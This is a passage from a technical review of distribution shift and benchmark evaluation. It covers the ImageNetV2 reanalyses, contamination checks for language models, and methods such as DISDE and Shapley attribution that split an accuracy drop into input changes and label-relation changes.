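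They then estimated what the drop would be if the sets had the same true selection frequencies. The original drop was 11.7 ± 1.0 points, and matching on the 40 new votes reduced it to 5.7. Estimates from 40 votes are still noisy, so they applied the jackknife, a standard method that measures how an estimate changes when one vote is left out and uses this to correct for the noise. This gave a drop of 4.6 points. Finally, they fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies and of how accuracy depends on them, which gave a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

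The last figure depends most on modelling assumptions, though varying the number of parameters changed it little. It may still be too high, because the model does not account for some workers clicking more readily than others. The old images had also passed two screenings, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one.

The correction also weakens the evidence that tuning was harmless. With the correction, a one-point gain on the old set goes with a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one. Gains still carry over, but they are no longer clearly larger on the new set.

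The other 8.1 points are an artefact if the question is whether classifiers have become too closely fitted to the old images. But the classifiers did make those errors, and anyone who plans to use them on hard-to-recognise photographs should expect similar ones.

### What relabelling and human accuracy add

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) examined the labels. Many ImageNet pictures show several things, such as a desk with a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, but the official label names only one. Three reviewers judged 182,597 distinct predictions by 72 models on about 40,000 images from both sets, and accepted any label that fit the picture. The models' accuracy was still 5 to 8 percentage points lower on the new images.

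Five people then trained for the task and labelled 1,000 images from each set in shuffled order. Each person's scores on the two sets differed by less than one point. The margin of error for such a difference is about two points, so the new images may be slightly harder for people, but the difference would be smaller than it is for the models.

The least accurate person scored 91.9% on the old set and 91.1% on the new. The best model started higher, at 95.5%, but fell to 89.6%. So the small drop in human accuracy doesn't come from people scoring too close to 100% for harder images to affect them much.

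The new images may be harder for models and casual viewers but not for trained viewers. That would reconcile the five labellers' results with the finding that crowd workers accept the new images less often. The crowd workers clicked through grids with little training, while the labellers had studied the classes for weeks.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* and argue that single labels cause most of the drop. Under the official labels, the models lost about 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11, and 78 of them lost less than one point. They lost 0 to 6 points on a measure that requires a model to find all the valid labels and gives equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels.

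However, the labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects. *Are we done with ImageNet?* supplied the labels for the old images, and *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) supplied them for the new ones. About 16% of the old images have more than one label, compared with 48% of the new. Part of this difference may come from the annotators. In a hand-labelled sample that Anzaku and colleagues attribute to Shankar's team, the shares were 30.0% and 34.4%. If the annotators of the new set accepted labels more readily, more answers would count as correct on that set, and the accuracy gap would shrink for that reason alone.

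The loss of 5 to 8 points is probably the better estimate of the drop that remains after relabelling, because the same people judged both sets, although it covers fewer and older models. The relabelling correction and Engstrom's probably overlap, since a picture full of objects may also get fewer clicks for any one of them, so it is not safe to subtract both from the same 11.7 points. The original figure overstated how badly classifiers generalise, but most models still show some drop in every reanalysis.

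### Matching tests for language models

For language models, evaluators can estimate difficulty from the answers of many models. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, did this for 25 tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and assumes that

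$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}.$$

This method accounts for the strength of the models that tried each question, because a simple failure rate would make a question look hard if only weak models had tried it. For most of the tests, Sun and colleagues used 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. The mix of easy and hard questions varied greatly between tests, so a model can score differently on two tests of the same skill without failing to generalise.

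But matching on such estimates can hide a real failure. If all 12 models have trouble with an unfamiliar style of question, the method will rate questions in that style as difficult. Evaluators who match for difficulty will then remove the drop, and with it the evidence that the style causes trouble. People's accuracy is a safer measure of difficulty because people may not share the models' weaknesses.

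### When the old score was too high

Contamination matters more for language models than for most image classifiers, because they learn from huge collections of web text and many tests are public. It can make ordinary new questions look like a shift. Suppose a model has memorised a share $c$ of the old test and answers other questions of that kind with accuracy $a$. Then

$$\text{old score}=c+(1-c)\,a,\qquad \text{new score}=a,\qquad \text{drop}=c\,(1-a).$$

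If a model answers 70% of unseen questions correctly and has memorised the answers to two thirds of the old test, it scores 90% on that test. It scores only 70% on new questions of exactly the same kind.

One common check compares a model's performance on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. If the model does worse on the later questions, many researchers conclude that the earlier ones had leaked into the training data. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the form of the questions.

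A language model turned theorems from a collection of 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints, spanning 26 months, into 1,643 problems that each take more than five steps to solve. Eight models with different training cutoffs scored on average 2.2 points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8) on problems from papers after their cutoff than on problems from earlier papers, perhaps because the later papers yielded easier problems.

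Zhang and colleagues then made *cloze* questions from the same papers by blanking out five important terms in each abstract. This time, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three of the models. These declines are small, and one model improved slightly under one of the three scoring methods. On papers from an earlier study, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Rewriting had a similar effect on older tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do worse on LiveCodeBench's programming contest problems if the problems appeared after the models' training cutoff. After a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions, the decline was no longer clear. On multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, rewording removed only part of the decline for GPT-4o-mini (from 7.6 points to 5.0) and GPT-3.5-turbo (from 2.7 to 0.6), while GPT-4 went from a loss of 1.0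 to a gain of 2.8.

Even without contamination, a model can be expected to do worse on questions about events after its training ended, because it cannot know about them. Contest problems may also get harder over time. A decline after the cutoff is therefore a reason to look for leaked questions, but does not prove that there were any.

The absence of a decline also does not show that the training data were clean. Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, whose training data are public, on questions based on 40 papers known to be in those data. For each answer, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had influenced it most. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of cloze questions, but for only 17.5% of problems that a language model had written from the same papers. The model's memory of the text apparently helped it less with the generated problems.

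### Reworded questions

Another check is to reword the old questions and see whether the score falls. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this with 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that described the main people or things without naming them.

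| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the paraphrases and 7.0 points on the indirect versions. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as a sign that the models rely on familiar wording, but their data support that only weakly.

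The sample is small. When a model answers two versions of the same $n$ questions, the margin depends on how many answers change. If $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the drop is $(b-c)/n$ and its 95% margin is about

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If a quarter of the answers changed, the margin of error for one model would be about 10 points. The losses of more than 13 points for Llama and Qwen would then probably be real, but GPT-4o-mini's loss of 6 could be due to chance. Averaging over six models helps less than it seems to, because they all answered the same 100 questions.

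Some of the numbers also look wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In another experiment, where the models filled in a word missing from a question, DeepSeek-R1 got 0% while the others got 50% to 62%. The most likely explanation is that the software failed to read its answers. Breaking down the same results by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points on the indirect versions instead of 7.0, though the two averages should nearly agree.

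Accuracy on the indirect versions fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and by only 5.1 points in mathematics. This does not fit well with Reddy M and Karmakar's argument that the drops were largest in the subjects whose questions are easiest to find online. Their separate web search flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions as contaminated, with the highest rate in science and mathematics. The comparison also uses few questions per subject, about 17 reworded ones and nine in the web search.

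Better data would still leave other explanations for a drop:

- The new version may be harder. An indirect description adds a step, since the model first has to work out what the question is about.
- The rewording may have introduced an ambiguity or changed the right answer.
- The model may be sensitive to wording in general, including the wording of questions it has never seen.
- The original wording may have contained a spurious cue, which the rewording removed.

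GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on paraphrases it had written itself, which suggests that style matters, though chance could account for much of the gain.

A control group would help. Evaluators can reword some questions that people wrote after the model's training ended, and compare the two drops:

$$D=(\text{old original}-\text{old reworded})-(\text{new original}-\text{new reworded}).$$

Suppose rewording the old questions lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to 75%. If rewording the new questions, which cannot have leaked, lowers its accuracy by the same amount, from 72% to 62%, then $D=0$. If its accuracy on the new questions stays at 72%, then $D$ is 10 points, and memorised wording becomes a good explanation. This assumes that rewording makes old and new questions harder by the same amount, which people could check by answering both versions of each question.

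A model may also have memorised something and still show no drop. Developers usually remove test questions from training data by looking for identical strings of words, which misses texts that match a question in meaning but not in wording. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such texts in part of the training data of Olmo 3, another model with public data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, had at least one equivalent there, as did 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces.

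They then trained the model on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the other half, which it had not seen in any form. It did not improve on TrueDetective, a related test. On a set of logic puzzles, training on reworded copies hardly helped.

Contamination of this kind still raises scores when the questions are reworded, and even on unseen questions from the same test. But the model's score falls on a different test of the same skill, as it would under a domain shift. In a sense the change of test is a domain shift, because the model has learned to solve one type of problem and the new test contains another.

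### Contamination detectors

Some methods look for contamination without rewriting anything. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 outcomes (60%) were correct.

LLM Dataset Inference uses the fact that a model usually predicts text better if it has trained on it. An auditor measures how well the model predicts each text in the suspect set and in a comparison set that it certainly never trained on, then tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. A small p-value is supposed to mean that the model trained on the suspect set, but the p-value will also be small if the suspect texts are simply more predictable. The result is therefore meaningful only if both sets come from the same distribution. With well-matched sets of 2,000 documents, the method was right in 28 of 32 cases.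 When the sets differed, as the training and test portions of a published benchmark often do, it sometimes wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the suspect set.

The other two methods failed for different reasons. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates an artificial comparison set, but 2,000 documents were too few to produce a realistic one, and the method was right in 12 of the 32 cases. CoDeC checks whether showing the model one example from a dataset helps it predict another. If the example doesn't help, the model has probably seen that kind of data before. CoDeC reported contamination in all 32 cases, so it was right in half of them.

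The detectors are therefore a poor way to tell contamination from shift. An evaluator who uses the new questions as the comparison set has to assume that they come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is what the evaluator is trying to establish. If the distribution has shifted, LLM Dataset Inference may report the shift as contamination.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of what went into the training data are still the most reliable evidence. Without such records, the best protection is to plan ahead, and Recht and colleagues suggest keeping part of any new test hidden for several years. If the hidden questions are chosen at random, the two parts differ only by chance in source, labelling and difficulty. A model that later does much better on the public part has almost certainly benefited from its publication. Equal scores are less informative, because when Spiesberger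 and colleagues trained their model on half of MuSR, its score rose on both halves.

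## Measuring how much of the drop comes from changed inputs

Once evaluators know that a drop is real, they can estimate how much of it comes from changed inputs (an input shift) and how much from changed labels for the same inputs (a label-relation shift). New data usually contain both changes, so evaluators can't directly observe how the model would have done with only one of them.

### How DISDE splits a drop

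*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) measures how much of the drop comes from changed inputs with a method called Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE). The method needs enough labelled examples from both source and target to evaluate the model, but not necessarily enough to train a new one.

Let $r_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ in the source data, and $r_Q(x)$ its expected loss on the same input in the target data. The model and the input are the same in both cases, so any difference must come from the labels. But evaluators can compare the two only for inputs that occur in both datasets. DISDE therefore makes the comparison on a *shared distribution* $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

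$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of $x$ in the source and target data. If either is zero, so is $s(x)$. The drop then becomes a sum of three terms:

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{harder mix}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]}_{\text{label relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{new inputs}}.$$

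- The harder-mix term is large if the target data contain more of the inputs that the model already found hard in the source data. Reweighting the source data and retraining may be enough.
- The label-relation term is large if the model does worse on the same inputs because their labels have changed. The repair may require new labels, or a variable that the model lacked.
- The new-inputs term is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the target data but rare or absent in the source data. The usual repair is to collect more of them.

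Suppose a classifier meets two kinds of input, $a$ and $b$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the source data | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Share in the target data | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Share in the shared distribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Error rate in the source data | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Error rate in the target data | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The shared distribution is half and half because $0.8\times0.2$ and $0.2\times0.8$ are equal. On that mix, the overall error would be $0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.20=0.125$ with the source error rates and $0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.35=0.225$ with the target error rates. The error rises by 0.045, from 0.08 to 0.125, because the mix is harder. It rises by another 0.10, to 0.225, because the relation between inputs and labels changed, and by another 0.075, to 0.30, because of new inputs. Changed inputs account for 12 of the 22 percentage points,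 and the changed relation between inputs and labels accounts for the other 10.

Real inputs rarely fall into two kinds that one can count. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the shared distribution with a *domain classifier*, a second model that learns to tell source inputs from target inputs without seeing their labels:

1. Run the original model on held-out source examples and on target examples, and record its loss on each.
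2. Train the domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs. For each input it gives a probability $\pi(x)$ that the input came from the target data.
3. Weight each source example by $\pi(x)$ and each target example by $1-\pi(x)$. The examples that count most are those that could easily have come from the other dataset.
4. Compute the weighted average loss in each dataset. These averages estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]$, and subtraction gives the three terms.
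5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data to obtain standard errors.

In the example, a perfect domain classifier would give $\pi(a)=0.2$ and $\pi(b)=0.8$. Among 1,000 source examples, the 800 of kind $a$ would have a total weight of $800\times0.2=160$, and the 200 of kind $b$ would also have $200\times0.8=160$. That is the half-and-half mix. If the target data make up a share $\alpha$ of the pooled examples instead of half, the weight for a source example becomes

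$$w_P(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,\pi(x)+\alpha\,(1-\pi(x))},$$

and the weight for a target example has $1-\pi(x)$ on top. This cancels the effect of the unequal sample sizes.

The shared distribution can be defined in other ways, such as making it proportional to the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on the choice. The method works for any measure that averages a loss over examples, such as the error rate, but not directly for the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses in a ratio.

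### Tests on census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts they had created, so they knew the cause of each one. Their models used census data to predict whether a person had a job. In one test, they trained a model on people in West Virginia without education as an input, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. In two other tests, they trained one model only on people aged 25 or under and another on data with too many people that age, then applied both to the general population.

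They also studied a classifier that identifies land use in satellite images. The training images were taken before 2013, while the target images were taken in 2016 or later and came from a different mix of world regions. The table shows how many percentage points of the accuracy drop each term accounts for, with standard errors in brackets.

| Experiment | Harder mix | Label relation | New inputs |
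|---|---|---|---|
| Census, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) |
| Census, trained only on people up to 25 | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) |
| Census, trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) |
| Satellite, ordinary training | 2.8 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.4) | 4.6 (0.2) |
| Satellite, domain adaptation | 0.3 (0.1) | 5.3 (0.4) | 1.5 (0.1) |

In the Maryland test, DISDE attributed three quarters of the loss to a change in the relation between the inputs and the label. This was correct, because two people with the same recorded data had different chances of a job in the two states if their education differed. When the researchers added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. However, DISDE did not identify education as the missing variable, so an analyst would have had to guess it.

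With the age-skewed data, the method again correctly attributed nearly all of the loss to the input terms. The model trained only on young people improved from 66% to 73% after the researchers added people of all ages. For the model trained on too many young people, reweighting the existing data alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Yet even for that model, the new-inputs term was more than twice as large as the harder-mix term, so anyone who acted on the larger term would have collected data unnecessarily. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms is partly arbitrary. It is safer to add them together and check separately whether the source data contain enough of the inputs in question.

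In the satellite experiment, Cai and colleagues examined DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a method meant to prevent such drops. DANN uses labelled source images and unlabelled target images to train a network to compute features that help identify land use but make it hard to tell source images from target images. ("Adversarial" here refers to the training procedure, not to an attacker.) DANN did no better on the target images than ordinary training. To see why, they applied DISDE to the learned representation $\varphi(X)$ instead of the images themselves.

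DANN cut the two input terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, as intended, but the label-relation term grew from zero to 5.3, so the total loss hardly changed. For example, suppose farmland makes up 30% of the source images and 50% of the target images. If DANN gives the features exactly the same distribution in both sets, some features must go with farmland more often in the target set than in the source set, so removing the input shift in the representation creates a label-relation shift.

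### Shapley attribution

DISDE divides a drop between inputs and labels. Evaluators may prefer to divide it between named causes, such as a new site and a missing cue. The obvious way is to introduce the causes one at a time and note how far accuracy falls at each step, but the answer then depends on the order. Suppose a classifier has these accuracies:

| | Cue unchanged | Cue changed |
|---|---|---|
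| Old domain | 90% | 70% |
| New domain | 82% | 50% |

Changing the domain first lowers performance by 8 points, and then changing the cue lowers it by another 32. Changing the cue first lowers performance by 20 points, and then changing the domain lowers it by another 20. *Shapley attribution*, a method from cooperative game theory, averages each change's effect over the two orders. It attributes $(8+20)/2=14$ points to the domain and $(32+20)/2=26$ to the cue, which add up to the full drop of 40.

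For a set $C$ of causes, let $v(T)$ be the drop when only the causes in $T$ are present. The share of cause $d$ is

$$\text{Attr}(d)=\sum_{T\subseteq C\setminus\{d\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|C|-|T|-1)!}{|C|!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{d\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the causes in $T$ come before $d$ in a random order. A cause that makes no difference in any combination gets a share of zero, and one that helps the model gets a negative share. The averaging splits equally the 12 points that the classifier loses only when both causes are present, so the shares don't show that this loss requires both.

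This method can be compared with DISDE by treating the inputs and the label relation as the two causes. In the example with inputs $a$ and $b$, changing the inputs first raises the error from 0.08 to 0.17, and changing the label relation then raises it to 0.30. Changing the label relation first raises the error from 0.08 to 0.15, and changing the inputs then raises it to 0.30. Averaged over the two orders, the inputs add 0.12 and the label relation adds 0.10, the same as DISDE gave. The two methods agree here because the half-and-half shared distribution is also the average of the source and target mixes. In general they differ, because DISDE gives little weight to inputs that are rare in either dataset.

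The formula needs the model's accuracy for every combination of causes, but target data usually cover only the combination in which everything has changed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) estimates the missing accuracies by reweighting source examples, much as DISDE does. The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and treats each variable's dependence on its direct causes as something that may have changed. The investigator has to supply the graph because the data alone do not generally determine it. For example, if a disease produces symptoms, a change in how common the disease is will also change how common the symptoms are, and the whole drop should be attributed to the disease, but if habits also produce the disease, the same drop may be attributable to the habits.

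In one test they trained a model on intensive-care records from the American Midwest to predict which patients would die, and applied it in the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age, and after the researchers restored older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. (They also applied the method to tumour images from different hospitals.)

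The exact percentages may be unreliable because the target sample had only 250 records. Zhang and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where they could calculate the true shares. There, the change in the label relation raised the loss by 0.169. The typical error of their estimate was about 0.18 with 1,000 simulated examples, which is about as large as the increase itself, and fell to about 0.04 with 50,000.

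### Finding the features responsible

A large label-relation term leaves open which features have changed their meaning. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the smallest correction that makes the old model work on the target data. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model's output $h(x)$ fixed and adds a term for each feature:

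$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}_Q[Y\mid X=x]\bigr)=h(x)+\sum_j\delta_j\,x_j.$$

The function $g$ converts the expected label to a scale on which effects can be added, such as log-odds for yes-or-no labels. SGShift fits the coefficients $\delta_j$ to the target labels with a penalty proportional to $\sum_j|\delta_j|$, which sets most of the coefficients to zero. Features with nonzero coefficients are the suspected sources of the shift. A stricter version, SGShift-K, adds an artificial copy of each feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real features do, but no connection to the label. SGShift-K selects a real feature only if it improves the fit more than its copy does.

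Lyu and colleagues tested this on three medical datasets in which they had changed the effect of randomly chosen features. They measured how often each method ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one; guessing would score 0.5. When few features had changed, SGShift-K scored between 0.86 and 0.99, and the best of the older methods scored between 0.76 and 0.83. On one dataset, 100 labelled target examples were enough to find more than half of the changed features at a false-positive rate of 5%.

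They also applied it to real shifts. In a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients need hospital care, respiratory failure became a weaker predictor after the Omicron variant arrived, and its role changed more than any other feature's. This fits the clinical finding that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. On the three medical datasets, correcting fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, while reweighting the inputs recovered at most 15%.

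Lyu and colleagues conclude that input shift alone cannot explain these losses. That is plausible, but the failure of reweighting is weak evidence for it, since they suspect their samples were too small for reweighting to work well. A correction fitted to the target labels will also help, even if no label has changed, when the source model was always wrong about a group that is rare in the source data but common in the target data. Another version, SGShift-A, tries to remove such errors by first fitting a correction common to both datasets.

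*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values for a related problem, explaining without labels why a model's *average prediction* has changed, for example why a bank's model now approves more loans. It divides the data into subgroups with a decision tree and attributes the change to shifts in their proportions, such as the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000. If the model is not itself a single tree, the method also reports how much of the change the subgroups leave unexplained.

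In one example, a model's predicted rate of malignant breast tumours was 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. A single change in the cell measurements accounted for most of the difference. But the later patients may have had fewer malignant tumours, in which case the model was right to change its predictions. ShapShift can show which changes in the inputs the model responded to, but evaluators need labels, or an assumption that replaces them, to find out whether the model made more errors.

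### When the target data have no labels

Labels often arrive late. A bank, for example, may learn only months later whether a borrower has defaulted. Most methods for such cases assume that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. They reweight the source examples until their inputs resemble the target inputs, then use the weighted error to estimate the target error.

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, show that the inputs do not have to match in every respect. Their method chooses the most even weights that make certain statistics of the source data equal those of the target data. Matching averages alone may not be enough. If the target values are −2 and +2 and the reweighted source values are −1 and +1, the averages agree, but we can't tell from the source data how the model does above 1.5. The method therefore divides each feature,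 and the model's own prediction, into ten ranges and matches the share of examples in each. In their experiments, this estimated the target error 30% to 70% better than competing methods.

They also bound the estimation error. Part of the bound depends on the smallest total error that any one model could achieve on the reweighted source data and the target data. If the same input has different labels in the two datasets, no model can do well on both, and no reweighting method can be expected to work. In the example with $a$ and $b$, perfect reweighting gives an estimated target error of $0.2\times0.05+0.8\times0.20=0.17$. The true error is 0.30, so the estimate misses 13 points of the 22-point drop.

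If evaluators can label a few target inputs, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) offers a way to choose them. The method is to label the inputs that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target data, then check how the model does on them. Many errors on these inputs suggest that the shift is harmful. Because these are the most unusual target inputs, the result may exaggerate the overall drop, and it reveals little about familiar inputs whose labels have changed.

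### Population changes and pipeline faults

The recorded inputs can also change when the world has not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. One month the data show much less listening. People may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave and the service should update the model. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and entered zeros, in which case their behaviour has not changed and the service should repair the software. The recorded inputs may look the same in both cases.

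The two cases also call for opposite assumptions when labels are missing. Reweighting treats a user with zero recorded listening like the inactive users in the source data. *Optimal transport* pairs target records with source records so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then copies the source labels to the target records. This assumes that only the measurements changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and measured the error in each method's estimate of the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

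| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption held, but when the assumption failed, the method's estimate was worse than assuming no change.

Their own method uses the pipeline's logs, which record faults such as failed matches and out-of-date tables. It reproduces the logged faults in labelled source data, for instance by blanking the same share of records. It then reweights the data to resemble the current population, using only variables that the faults did not affect, and measures the model's performance on them. Repeating the calculation with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would improve performance.

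On 12 tabular datasets with simulated missing values, the method's average error in estimating accuracy was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. But on loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score than the method did.

A twelve-week simulation of the streaming service showed that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, a failed match affected a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little, while an error in how the system recorded payment methods did more harm. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that occurred as the rate at which subscribers left nearly doubled. Reweighting on unaffected variables cannot reproduce a change in how similar customers behave. Most of the tests also assumed that engineers had already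 identified every fault, and the estimates got worse when some faults went unnoticed.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* that companies map the whole system in advance to help find the faults. Investigators would first locate the responsible subsystem, then the faulty component, and look for causes in the outside world only if the pipeline seems sound. Leest and colleagues have not yet tested this approach.

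### When source and target barely overlap

All reweighting methods depend on source examples that resemble the target data. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ have shares of 0.99 and 0.01 in the source data and 0.01 and 0.99 in the target data. The shared distribution is still half and half. But among 1,000 source examples, only ten are of kind $b$, and they carry half of the total weight. A common rule for the effective number of examples is

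$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which gives about 40 here, compared with 640 for the original shares. If the true error rate on $b$ is 20%, ten examples estimate it with a margin of about 25 points either way. A domain classifier that is almost always right is therefore a warning that the split may be unreliable.

If $b$ never occurs in the source data, the shared distribution contains only $a$. With the original target data, the error then rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and DISDE assigns 0.05 to the label relation and 0.20 to new inputs. It would assign the same 0.20 to new inputs whatever caused the errors on $b$, because the source data has no label relation for $b$ to compare with. Similarly, for the census model trained only on people up to 25, the label-relation term of zero means that the relation was stable for young people, but gives no information about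 anyone older. If the datasets have no inputs in common, the split is not valid.

Chen and Xia avoid this by pairing source and target inputs so as to keep the total distance between them small. The average distance between paired inputs, plus a small penalty that makes the pairing unique, measures the input shift $S_X$. The average difference between their label distributions measures the label-relation shift $S_{Y|X}$. Together they limit how high the target error can be:

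$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+L_X\,S_X+L_Y\,S_{Y|X},$$

where $L_X$ and $L_Y$ are the fastest rates at which the loss can change as the input or the label changes. Both measures exist even if the datasets do not overlap. But the formula gives an upper limit, and its terms do not add up to the actual drop. They also depend on how one measures distance. Two photographs of the same bear by day and by night are far apart pixel by pixel, and may be close together in a learned representation.

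Overlap is nearly always a problem for images. Liu and He showed that a network can often identify which collection a photograph came from, so a domain classifier that works on whole photographs may find hardly any overlap. A learned representation discards detail and usually overlaps more, which makes the estimates steadier, but the share of the drop attributed to changed inputs then covers only the changes that the representation retains.

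### What the split reveals about the three causes

The classifier that recognises bears only by their background fails because of an input shift in whole photographs, but a label-relation shift in the learned representation. Bears on an unusual background make up 10% of the source data, 30% of the target data and 16% of the shared distribution. The classifier gets all of these wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy drops by 20 points from source to target. On whole photographs, DISDE attributes 6 of those points to the harder mix, 14 to new inputs and none to the label relation. On the learned representation, it attributes all 20 to the label relation.

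An attack can give almost the same result. Suppose an attacker alters two in nine of the target photographs so that the classifier gets them wrong. The source data contains no altered photographs, so comparing whole photographs attributes all 20 points of the drop to new inputs. But the alteration may make the network compute the features it normally computes for a brown bear when it sees a polar bear, and vice versa. The representation then contains nothing new, and those features go with the wrong label more often than before. Night photographs may have the same effect if darkness makes the network compute misleading features.

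| Cause of a 20-point drop | Split on whole photographs | Split on the learned representation |
|---|---|---|
| Background cue becomes less reliable | Inputs 20, labels 0 | Inputs 0, labels 20 |
| Attacker alters two photographs in nine | Inputs 20, labels 0 | Inputs 0, labels 20 if the altered features look familiar |
| Half of the photographs come from night-time | Inputs 20, labels 0 | Inputs 0, labels 20 if the night features look familiar |
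| Annotators at the new site use different definitions | Inputs 0, labels 20 | Inputs 0, labels 20 |

A large label-relation term on complete inputs is the most informative result, because it counts against a background cue and against an attack that leaves the animal recognisable. It suggests that evaluators should check how people defined the labels or took the measurements and, with tabular data, look for a missing variable, as in Maryland. A large input term on whole photographs rules out much less, since a cue, an attack or poor light can each produce it. If the same drop appears in the label-relation term when evaluators use the learned representation instead, the network has probably lost information it needed to tell the cases apart, but any of those three causes could be responsible.

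Shapley attribution can be more specific if the investigator already suspects a cue and has recorded it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below five or not. They mislabelled a quarter of the images, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time, while colour matched the label in 85% of the source images. An ordinary network learned to rely on colour, and when colour became less reliable in the target data, the method correctly attributed the whole drop to the relation between colour and label. For a second network, trained to do well even on the group of images where it did worst, the method attributed almost nothing to colour.

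This worked because the causal graph listed colour as a separate variable. If nobody had recorded the colour, the method could only have attributed the drop to the images as a whole.

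## Testing for dataset bias

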